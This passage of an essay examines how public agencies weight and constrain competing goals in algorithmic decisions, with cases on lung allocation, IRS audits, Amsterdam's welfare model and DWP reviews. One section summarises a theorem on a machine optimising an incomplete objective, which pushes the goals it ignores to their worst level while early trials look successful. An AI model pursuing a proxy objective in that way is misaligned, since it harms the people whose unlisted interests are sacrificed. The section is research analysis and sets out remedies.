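With weights of 50 per cent for illness, 20 for cost and 30 for the gap, Y scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.59 and wins. If the department keeps cost at 20 and moves weight from the gap to illness, X wins once the weight on illness passes about 58. Two managers who want 50 and 55 for illness would both choose Y, so they don't need to resolve that difference.

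The weights also imply a dollar value for each outcome. With weights of 50/20/30, averting 40 illnesses is worth 0.5 and saving $250,000 is worth 0.2, so averting one illness is worth $15,625. Closing the gap by one point is worth $37,500, or 2.4 illnesses. With weights of 60/20/20, averting an illness is worth $18,750 and closing the gap by a point is worth $25,000. Managers may find it easier to decide whether they would let two people fall ill to close the gap by one point than whether equal treatment should have a weight of 20 or 30 per cent.

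These trade-offs depend on the range of each scale as well as on the weights. Suppose we add a fourth policy, Q, which averts 70 illnesses for $400,000 and leaves a gap of 42 points. Nobody would choose Q, because Y is better in every respect. But the gap now ranges from 2 points to 42, so X's gap of 12 scores 0.75 and Y's gap of 6 scores 0.90. With the weights still at 50/20/30, X scores 0.725 and Y scores 0.68, so adding Q has moved X ahead of Y.

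The weight of 30 per cent used to cover a 10-point difference and now covers a 40-point one, so each point counts for a quarter as much. To keep the old trade-offs, the department would have to give the gap about 63 per cent, illness 26 and cost 11, and Y would rank first again. So nobody can answer "how important is fairness?" with a weight. Decision analysts instead ask how much an improvement from the worst result to the best on one goal is worth compared with the same improvement on another, though people often give much the same weight whatever the range.

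### What a manager can settle without weights

The department did not need weights to reject Q, because Q is not on the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. X, Y and Z are on it. Finding the frontier lets managers drop bad options they can all agree to reject and see what they would give up by choosing each remaining one, but it does not determine which one they should choose.

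A weighted sum can also miss options on the frontier. Suppose Y is not available, and the only compromise between X and Z averts 70 illnesses for $400,000 with a gap of 9 points. Its scaled results are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.30, so it can never score more than 0.40, while at least one of X and Z always scores 0.50 or more. No set of weights will select it, although a manager might reasonably prefer it to either extreme. To represent her preference, she would need curved scales, on which the first ten extra illnesses averted count for more than the next ten.

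### When a goal is missing from the list

A score reflects only the goals included in it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed what happens when a machine pursues some of a person's goals and ignores the rest. In their model, the person cares about L features of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. She gives the machine an objective that covers only J of these features, where J is less than L, and the machine optimises that objective as far as it can.

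The first proof shows that if the machine settles at any point, every unlisted feature will be at its lowest possible level. If an unlisted feature were above that level, the machine could reduce it to get slightly more of a listed one. This may be tolerable if the lowest level is not too bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which a machine optimizing an incomplete list of goals is certain to push overall welfare below any given level, however low. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states at or above any given level of welfare must be compact). The second is that at least one unlisted feature can fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each feature becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, the more of it there is. They also prove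 the converse, that without the first condition this harm is not guaranteed.

A website that recommends content illustrates the model. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and welfare is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, a total of 16. The best possible result is 5 for each, a total of 20. A system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement may pass through that point, but it will continue until those two reach about 7.1 each and the others reach zero, for a total of 14.1. On that path, welfare rises at first, so an early trial would look like a success.

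The theorem is less worrying for a department that chooses once between X, Y and Z. The department can do no worse than the worst of the three, and whoever drew them up presumably had some unlisted goals in mind. The theorem matters more when staff pursue an objective for years and can move resources around. If the score leaves out inspectors' advice to new owners, the hours spent on it will tend to go to work that the score includes. Even then, laws and professional habits usually limit how far an omitted goal is neglected, and the theorem assumes no such limit.

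Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine can hold every unlisted feature constant, so that any gain on the listed ones is a real gain, but this is hard when nobody knows what the unlisted features are. Or the person can keep revising the objective. If the machine reduces unlisted features only to free resources it can use for listed ones, she can list the features that currently add the most welfare per unit of resource, let the machine work for a while, and then update the list. This guarantees improvement as long as the machine does not change the world faster than she can react. The theorem therefore supports both listing more goals and continuing to revise the list.

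### Weights on people

Economists use a similar formula, a social welfare function, to score a policy by what it does for everyone it affects. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, applied one to decisions about whom to hire or lend to. A planner chooses whom to select so as to maximise

Σ ψ(g) × θ(g, w) × t(g, w) × P(g, w),

where the sum runs over every combination of group g and other characteristics w. P is the share of the population with that combination, t is the chance that the planner selects them, and θ is their average outcome if she does, such as their productivity at work. The welfare weight ψ states how much an outcome counts for each group. A planner who wants to help a disadvantaged group gives it a higher ψ.

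She should then select people in order of ψ × θ until the places run out. If the weights are 1.25 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for everyone else, and the last place goes to someone with a weighted score of 0.50, members of the disadvantaged group need a predicted outcome of 0.40 and others need 0.50. Her concern for equity changes these thresholds, but Rambachan and colleagues prove that it gives her no reason to change the predictions. She should therefore train the most accurate model she can, using every available characteristic, including group membership. Supporters of better prediction also recommend separating prediction from the value judgments used in selection.

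Rambachan and colleagues find that this holds even when the recorded outcome is biased. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that extra inputs can make a model worse when it predicts a proxy. The two findings are compatible because the planner in the first corrects the model's output, using her beliefs about how the proxy differs from the true outcome for each kind of person. In the arrest example, she would know roughly how many more offenders the police catch in one neighbourhood than in the other. A court that ranks people by predicted arrests makes no such correction. Rambachan and colleagues' result is sound, but few organisations have the knowledge it requires.

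It also assumes that the person who sets the weights makes the decisions. But private employers do their own hiring, and some discriminate. In that case, Rambachan and colleagues find that a regulator who can inspect the data, training procedure and decision rule should still let firms use any characteristic that predicts the outcome. A regulator who can't inspect them has to restrict which characteristics firms may use, much as existing discrimination law does for human decisions.

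### Rides to court

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, weight the gap between groups instead. Their example is a hypothetical programme of free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. People who miss a court date can end up in jail, and some miss it because they have no way to get there.

The obvious method, ranking clients by how much a ride raises their chance of attending court per dollar spent, favors people who live near the courthouse because their rides cost less. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away. The researchers used 22,283 cases and assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile and that everyone who gets one attends. Under this ranking, a budget of $80,000 would provide an average of $7.40 per White client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

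They therefore score a policy by

U = average value of its decisions − Σ λ(g) × |average spending on group g − average spending overall|.

The first term can include several goals. In the example, a ride has value in itself, and the policymaker chooses a constant that sets how much appearing in court is worth relative to the ride. Both are worth more if the client often encounters the police, who might arrest him on an open warrant. The second term subtracts a penalty for unequal spending, scaled by λ. The penalty disappears once spending is equal, whereas a welfare weight in the economists' formula keeps favouring the disadvantaged group regardless of the gap.

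Finding the best policy within a budget is then a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Solving one with 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five possible actions took one or two seconds. This speed depends on the form of the score. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prove that the problem can become computationally intractable if policymakers may choose any utility function.

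The researchers suggest showing the policymaker a series of concrete choices and picking the λ that best fits her answers, so she doesn't have to think of a value herself. They also plot a Pareto frontier for an invented population in which rides help one group less on average. One axis shows court appearances and the other shows that group's share of rides. Handing out rides at random gives each group an equal share but is below the frontier, because the same shares could produce more appearances. Maximising appearances and requiring exactly equal shares are both on the frontier, but a policymaker who cares about both goals may well reject both options.

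The researchers asked 136 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, to consider a county with equal numbers of Black and White residents, where Black residents live further from the court. The great majority would accept more people going to jail in exchange for more rides for Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half the rides on average, but answers varied widely within each party. An agency that adopted the average would therefore go against the preferences of many of the people it asked.

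An agency can estimate how much rides help by giving them out at random or by running an adaptive experiment, which gradually offers more rides to the kinds of client they seem to help. In simulations based on the county's records, adaptive experiments gave participants better results during the experiment and often found a better policy sooner. The penalty for unequal spending doesn't change the researchers' estimates of how much data a trial needs, because an agency can calculate what a policy spends on each group without knowing whether the rides work. The researchers acknowledge that American law forbids optimising for equality between protected groups in some settings.

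### A points score for donor lungs

The United States has allocated donated lungs by a weighted score since March 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the country's organ allocation rules, calls this system continuous distribution. Whenever lungs become available, the system gives each candidate a Composite Allocation Score out of 100 and offers the lungs to the highest scorer first. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the original points and a revision that took effect on 7 May 2026.

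| Part of the score | Original points | Points since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over a year on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology that makes a match harder to find: blood type, antibodies, height | 15 | 14.17 |
| Access: being under 18 (originally 20 points) or a past living donor (5) | 25 | 23.61 |
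| Closeness of the donor's hospital to the candidate's | 10 | 15 |

Some of the scales are curved. The urgency scale, for example, gives most of its points to people close to death. Under the original points, a candidate predicted to survive the whole year got nothing for urgency, and one predicted to survive half the year got only 4.2 of the 25 points. A part's percentage is also a poor guide to how much it matters in practice. Two adults who have never donated an organ both get zero for access, so the original 25 points for urgency made up a third of all the points that could separate them.

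The revision began after the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, found that more organs were going to people out of the order the score had set, and that the rise correlated with the introduction of continuous distribution. OPTN's Board decided that lungs were travelling too far and that the match lists involved too many hospitals. In November 2025 it used its emergency powers to raise the weight on closeness from 10 to 15 per cent and reduce the other weights in proportion. The resolution applied the 15 per cent weight to every active organ policy with a similar component, whatever scale that policy used.

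For lungs, the Board changed the scale as well. Under the old formulas, a candidate whose hospital was 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points less than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula, the difference is 9 points. Raising the weight on the old scale would have increased the difference only to about 1.9 points, so most of the change comes from the new scale, which the percentage weights don't show. Suppose the two candidates are otherwise alike, and the nearer one is predicted to survive the whole year without a transplant. The further candidate used to match the nearer one's score if his own predicted survival was about 275 days. Now it has to be as short as about 100 days.

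Many people who treat lung patients disliked the change. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, OPTN's lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the points. In the public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, directors of lung programmes in California and Washington object that the new distance scale is steeper and will reduce their patients' access to lungs. One commenter, who works at an OPTN member institution, opposed the change at first but later partly accepted it. He points out that the other parts of the score keep the same proportions to one another, and thinks more weight on distance could give hospitals less reason to keep patients waiting until they are extremely ill, though he expects that deaths on the waiting list may rise at first.

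In *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, Okada (2026) suggests why distance causes such disputes. In his model, regions that share one waiting list waste fewer organs, so every region could gain. But a rule that treats all patients equally can take so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that they would do better on their own. He proposes a method that searches the Pareto frontier for priorities that leave each region at least about as well off as before. The scheme depends on each region's willingness to take part, which is easy to omit from a list of medical goals.

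The original score seems to have done fairly well. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reviews the early evidence and reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss in short-term survival after surgery. Access appears to have improved for women, short candidates and some patients whose antibodies rule out many donors. But organs travelled further, and candidates with blood type O remained at a disadvantage even though they get the most points for blood type. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can also go to candidates of every other blood type. OPTN had already adjusted the allocation for blood type in September 2023, and was planning another correction when the Board put distance first. A modelling study reported in the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy found that policies that emphasise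 distance push type O candidates further down the list.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the score, because other parts of transplant medicine were also changing and some lungs went to people out of order. OPTN plans to track deaths, travel and out-of-order offers under the new weights and give its lung committee monthly figures. The emergency change lapses after twelve months unless the Board adopts it permanently, and HRSA (2026) set 3 July 2026 as the deadline for public comments.

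### Kidneys in 2026

OPTN's kidney committee has spent years on a similar score. By October 2023, it had agreed on a scale for each part and was adjusting the weights with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (OPTN, 2023). The researchers simulated how kidneys would be shared out, and the committee looked at transplant rates for children, access for patients with few compatible donors, and how far kidneys would travel. This is close to choosing a point on a Pareto frontier, because the committee could judge a set of weights by its likely results instead of by how important each part sounded. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, write that the tools for designing such policies had advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995.

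*Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) set out the committee's latest weights in early 2025, when the score was still out for consultation. One commenter on OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) questioned whether small differences in score mean anything. An additive score will always put a candidate with 40.2 points ahead of one with 40.1, even if the survival estimates behind the points are much less precise than that. An attendee at one meeting thought the system closely resembled an earlier kidney model that the transplant community had rejected.

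The work then appears to have stalled. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency told OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with organs being allocated out of order. As of January 2026, HRSA and OPTN's Board were reviewing a draft procedure for placing kidneys that hospitals often turn down.

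## The case for treating fairness as a limit rather than a weight

A weighted score will accept any amount of unequal treatment if the other gains are large enough. In the earlier example, policy X left a gap of 12 points between the inspection rates of the best-covered and worst-covered districts, and it still won once illness had a weight of about 60 per cent. Supporters of limits think this is the wrong way to treat people. Diners in the worst-covered district have a claim to the same protection as everyone else, and it is no answer to tell them that the city saved money or that fewer people fell ill elsewhere. The department should rule out policies that treat districts too unequally, and then pick the best of the rest:

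maximise illnesses averted, subject to a gap of no more than 6 points.

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If respect for rights is a goal, a government may violate one person's rights to prevent more violations elsewhere, but it may not do so if rights are constraints. Discrimination law often works as a constraint. An employer who refuses to hire women generally cannot defend the refusal by showing that it saved money.

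Limits are also easier to state and check. Managers who can't decide whether equal treatment deserves a weight of 20 or 30 per cent may still agree that no district's inspection rate should be more than 6 points below another's. An auditor can test that by counting inspections, but she would need the whole formula and the range of every scale to test a weight. Limits are less sensitive to irrelevant options, too. Adding policy Q reversed the weighted ranking of X and Y, but it doesn't change how they compare under a 6-point cap.

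### Which rates should be equal

A gap between inspection rates is only one measure of unequal treatment. Suppose the north and south of the city have 100 restaurants each, and half of those in the north and a quarter of those in the south have a violation. These shares are the districts' base rates. The table shows which restaurants the department inspected and which of the others have violations, though the department would not know the latter.

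| Restaurants | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected, with a violation | 40 | 20 |
| Inspected, without a violation | 10 | 5 |
| Not inspected, with a violation | 10 | 5 |
| Not inspected, without a violation | 40 | 70 |

These counts give five common measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Inspected, out of all restaurants | 50% | 25% |
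| True positive rate | Inspected, out of those with a violation | 80% | 80% |
| False discovery rate | Without a violation, out of those inspected | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | Inspected, out of those without a violation | 20% | 6.7% |
| False positive share | Inspected without a violation, out of all restaurants | 10% | 5% |

Researchers call equal selection rates *statistical parity* and equal true positive rates *equal opportunity*. The department could say in its defense that it catches the same share of violations in both districts, and that the same share of its visits in each find no violation. But among owners with clean kitchens, those in the north are three times as likely as those in the south to lose a morning to an inspection.

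The department cannot fix this without creating another difference. Write r for the base rate, t for the true positive rate and d for the false discovery rate. Correct picks make up r × t of all restaurants. They are also a share 1 − d of all picks, so the wrong picks come to r × t × d / (1 − d). Dividing by the share of restaurants without a violation gives

false positive rate = r / (1 − r) × d / (1 − d) × t.

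If the model catches the same share of violations in both districts, and the same share of visits goes to clean restaurants, the false positive rate has to be higher where the base rate is higher, unless the model never picks a clean restaurant or never picks a bad one. To lower the north's rate to 6.7 per cent while wasting only a fifth of visits there, the department would have to catch 27 per cent of the north's violations, compared with 80 per cent of the south's. Statistical parity causes a similar conflict. If inspectors visit the same share of restaurants in each district and waste the same share of visits, they will find equally many violations in each, which is a smaller fraction of the north's total.

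The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used an equation of this kind in 2017 to analyse a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants in one Florida county were almost twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk label and then not reoffend. Northpointe, which made the software, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inspecting Algorithms for Bias* (2017), the computer scientist Krishna Gummadi thought both claims were right, because the two organisations had used different measures and the recorded rates of reoffending differed by race.

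A department can narrow several gaps at once, even though the equation rules out exact equality. If better predictions cut the false discovery rate to 5 per cent in both districts, and the model still caught 80 per cent of violations, the false positive rates would fall to 4.2 and 1.4 per cent. The gap between them would shrink from 13 points to 3, and the other two rates would stay equal. A department can therefore meet a set of caps in some cases where it can't make every rate equal.

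An auditor can calculate the selection rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share from inspection records. The other two measures also depend on conditions in kitchens that nobody inspected, so the department can estimate them only if it inspects some restaurants at random.

### The price of a limit

A 6-point cap rules out X, which averts 100 illnesses but has a gap of 12 points. Of the remaining policies, Y averts the most illnesses, 80, and has a gap of 6 points. Leaving cost aside, the department gives up 20 averted illnesses to narrow the gap by 6 points, or about 3.3 illnesses per point. Choosing Z would narrow the gap by another 4 points but avert 20 fewer illnesses, or 5 per point. A manager without a cap would therefore also choose Y if she thought narrowing the gap by a point was worth between 3.3 and 5 averted illnesses.

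Narrowing the gap requires a smaller sacrifice if cost counts, because Y is $200,000 cheaper than X. The first set of weights in the earlier example valued an averted illness at $15,625. At that value, the saving offsets 12.8 of the 20 illnesses, so the net loss is equivalent to only 1.2 illnesses for each point the gap narrows.

Critics conclude that a limit amounts to a weight that nobody had to defend. A weight states how many extra illnesses the department will accept to narrow the gap by one point, whereas under a limit that number changes with circumstances. If contaminated shellfish reached the city and X could now avert 200 illnesses while Y still averted 80, the same cap would mean accepting 20 extra illnesses for each point the gap narrowed, a figure nobody in the department had agreed to. The cap also gives no credit for narrowing the gap below 6 points, and it rules out a policy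 with a gap of 6.1 points however many illnesses that policy averts. The department could meet the cap by cancelling visits in the best-covered district, which would make nobody safer. A minimum, such as one visit to every restaurant every two years, avoids that last problem.

Defenders reply that a right does not have a price, although a determined observer could infer prices from anyone's conduct. A witness who turns down $10,000 to lie in court is not holding out for $11,000. Putting a price on a wider gap also means that a rich district can offer to pay for extra visits, and the department ought to consider the offer. People in the neglected district can then complain only that the department miscalculated, whereas a limit on the gap lets them complain that the department exceeded it.

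This argument is convincing for a rule that forbids officials to treat two identical applications differently because of the applicant's nationality, since the rule prohibits an act and officials can always obey it. It is less convincing for a 6-point cap. Nobody has a right to a gap of 6 points rather than 5 or 7, and whoever chose the number presumably considered what would be lost with a smaller one. Someone who refuses to accept discrimination in exchange for other benefits can still want to know what would be lost under that cap before agreeing to it.

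### Large costs and small ones

Researchers disagree about how much such limits hinder a model's other goals in practice. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues studied decisions about which defendants to hold before trial. They proved that applying a single risk threshold to everyone does the most for public safety. Adding a limit, such as equal detention rates or equal false positive rates, generally requires a different threshold for each race. Using records from Broward County, Florida, they found that the loss of public safety can be large. They also pointed out that a single threshold satisfies one common idea of equality, because it holds everyone to the same standard.

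In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied programmes with limited places in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They adjusted the selection threshold for each group, aiming to reach a similar share of the people who needed help in each. This substantially narrowed the gaps between groups, and the selections were about as accurate as before.

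Both results can be right, because the loss from a limit depends on how far it moves an organisation from the list it would otherwise choose. Suppose inspectors visit every restaurant with at least a 40 per cent chance of a violation, and that in each district the restaurants near the cut-off are one percentage point apart. Moving one visit from north to south replaces a restaurant at 40 per cent with one at 39, so inspectors find 0.01 fewer violations on average. The second move replaces 41 with 38 and loses another 0.03. Five moves lose 0.25 violations in total, ten lose 1 and twenty lose 4, so doubling the number of moves quadruples the loss. The twentieth move skips a northern restaurant with a 59 per cent chance of a violation to visit a southern one with a 20 per cent chance.

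A small adjustment near the cut-off barely reduces performance on the main objective, but equal detention rates for groups with very different predicted risks may require a large adjustment. Any department with calibrated scores can calculate this loss before it sets a cap, which is more useful than a general judgment about whether fairness greatly reduces performance.

### Choosing whom to audit for tax

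These calculations take the target variable as given, but the target may cause the gap. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax agency, using about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed.

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood (an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people). They combined the three using Bayes' rule, assuming that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. That assumption is unlikely to be exactly true, so they compared the probabilities with the race that about 2.5 million taxpayers had reported on North Carolina's voter register and found a reasonably close match.

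They then estimated the gap in two ways. First, they counted a taxpayer with a 70 per cent probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same names and neighbourhoods. Second, they fitted a straight line relating audits to the probability and compared its values at 0 and 1. This overstates the gap if people with higher probabilities face more audits than others of the same race, perhaps because they are poorer. The North Carolina records suggested that both conditions hold, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

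By those estimates, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than the rate for everyone else, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. The rate for the whole population was 0.54 per cent. Much of the difference arose among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Black claimants were audited at higher rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so larger amounts owed do not explain the difference.

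The IRS keeps its method of selecting taxpayers for audit confidential, so Elzayn and colleagues simulated alternatives using nearly 72,000 research audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. The main IRS programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. A simulated model with that target selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others, while one that targeted total underpaid tax selected them at a lower rate.

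Targeting credit errors selects different people than targeting total underpaid tax. The claimants who underpay most are disproportionately non-Black and tend to underreport business income so heavily that they appear to qualify for the credit. A model that targets only credit errors misses most of what they owe. Returns from Black claimants more often seem to break the rules about which children a taxpayer may claim, and those mistakes show up as credit errors. If the same number of claimants were audited, targeting total underpaid tax would find more of it and reduce Black taxpayers' share of audits. Each audit would cost more, presumably because checking business accounts takes longer than checking where a child lives.

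A cap on the racial gap would have been a clumsy remedy. The IRS would have had to guess each taxpayer's race to apply it, and if it had kept the same target, it would have met the cap by ignoring some of the credit errors it was looking for. Changing the target addresses more of the cause, but it reverses the gap among claimants instead of closing it, so someone who wants equal audit rates would still object. Measuring the gap was still necessary to discover the problem.

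### Amsterdam's Smart Check

From the start, Amsterdam built a fairness test into Smart Check, a model that would screen welfare applications and pick out those that deserved investigation. Dutch authorities had already harmed innocent people with biased algorithms in the welfare system, according to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, and the city wanted to avoid repeating this.

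The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by investigative journalists who obtained the city's code and test results. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers. The model used 15 pieces of information, excluding gender and ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

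The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The results for its first model show how much that decision mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

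Non-Dutch applicants do worse on every measure except the false discovery rate. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones deserved an investigation. Because these base rates differ, the measures were bound to conflict. Even the base rates depend on judgement, because staff could, as the city admitted, interpret "investigation-worthy" in different ways.

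Equalising the false positive share would not have given innocent applicants equal treatment either. If it had been 15 per cent for both groups, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 37 per cent chance of selection, against 28 per cent for an innocent Dutch applicant, because the same number of mistakes would have fallen on a smaller group of innocent people.

Before using the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it picked, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly picked people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality. Caseworkers had different biases. They needlessly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

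The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that deserved an investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and the outcome, and the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in presenting such trade-offs as a mathematical certainty, but reweighting did not make this model more accurate.

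From June to August 2023, the city used the new version on all incoming applications. The gap reversed, and the model now wrongly picked Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly picked women 22 per cent more often than men. The model failed at its main purpose too, since investigations increased and their chance of finding a problem hardly changed. In late November, the city announced it would shelve the pilot.

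The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half the cases in the training data deserved an investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people on welfare, so a threshold that suited the training data would select too many people. A higher threshold could have fixed that. It is less clear why the gap reversed, though chance may have played a part because the data covered only three months of applications.

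The research platform openresearch.amsterdam gives a different account, in which the pilot did well on its chosen measures and the city council ended it over concerns, including bias and the use of personal data, that it shared with a body representing the people affected. Lighthouse Reports is the better source on performance because it worked from counts the city supplied, although the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The council may well have had reasons to stop that did not depend on the numbers.

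Smart Check shows that meeting a limit on old cases does not guarantee meeting it on new ones. It is also some evidence for limits, because the city had chosen a measure in advance and kept tracking it, so it found the reversal during a three-month pilot instead of years later.

### Choosing Universal Credit claims to review

Britain is testing a model on a much larger benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent £79.2 billion on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, in 2025–26. It overpaid an estimated £6.7 billion, or 8.5 per cent, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). DWP staff carry out Targeted Case Reviews to check whether existing claimants receive the right amount. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect these reviews to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

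In December 2024, a minister told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions did not use algorithmic risk scores to select Universal Credit reviews, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). The department has since confirmed that it is trialling a machine-learning model to help choose cases, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports. Staff will still make every decision about a claim. The department will keep some of the model's criteria confidential, which it considers necessary to protect the benefit system. The department's most senior official, Dame Sarah Healey, said that existing equality standards would apply to the trial and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly.

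There is a good case for trying to choose more accurately whom to review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error, so nearly four in five of the people under review were apparently receiving the right amount. A more accurate model could spare many of them the stress of a review.

The department's earlier model gives some reason for concern. Since 2021, the department has used machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it covered, including age, disability and nationality. A statistically significant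 disparity is not necessarily large or unjustified, since base rates may differ. In August 2026, the IMA, a citizens' rights watchdog, closed its examination of possible nationality discrimination with no further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

When the Department for Work and Pensions reassessed that model's fairness, it considered the statistics alongside the amount of fraud, the safeguards and the delay to people's payments. Its *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes this as a way to judge whether continued use was "reasonable and proportionate". This makes unequal treatment one consideration among several, which is closer to a weight than a limit.

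The choice of target could matter as much for these reviews as it did for tax audits. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review can also find that somebody receives too little. Across all benefits, claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion in 2025–26 through their own errors. If the department trains the model only on overpayments, the model will not learn to select these people for review.

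The department may already have the means to check a fairness limit properly. Each year it estimates fraud and error by examining a statistical sample of claims, including Universal Credit claims. Like the random tax audits, the sample can show what happens in cases a model would not have picked. If the sample is large enough and records the relevant characteristics, the department could compare false positive rates between groups.

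In October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, what proportion the department upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) reports the answer that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the trial, because a review is not a fraud investigation and staff decide what happens after one. But the answer gave no rates for any group, and without them nobody outside the department can check whether the model stays within a limit.

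## The case for letting the people affected set the goals

Somebody has to choose the 6-point cap, as with any target or weight. In most of the cases so far, managers, officials or expert committees made these choices. Supporters of participation object that managers are only one party among several. Diners fall ill, cooks lose shifts when a kitchen closes, and owners pay for repairs, so on this view all of them should have a say in what the health department's model is for.

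They also know about costs that managers don't see. An inspection record won't show that a visit at noon cost a café its lunch trade. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a food charity whose staff assumed that volunteer drivers cared mainly about short trips. When the drivers set out their own priorities, some cared just as much about how needy the recipients were. One staff member wondered whether she had been hearing only from the drivers who complained.

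The people who bear a model's errors often have the least power to correct them. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where this is true of the communities under the heaviest surveillance. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) similarly argue in *Designing for Proactive Accountability* that new technologies in general leave marginalised communities with little power to address harms until after they occur. And if people reject a goal, it doesn't matter how well a computer optimises it. The standard example is a plan for school start times in Boston.

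### School start times in Boston

Boston's public schools spent $120 million in 2016 busing nearly 30,000 students to school. One bus serves several schools, so the district staggered their start times at roughly 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73 per cent of secondary students started at or before 8:00, which American paediatricians consider too early for teenagers. A third of elementary schoolchildren got out after 4:00. Route Fifty (2019) reports that 30 per cent of Black students started before 8:00, compared with 10 per cent of white students.

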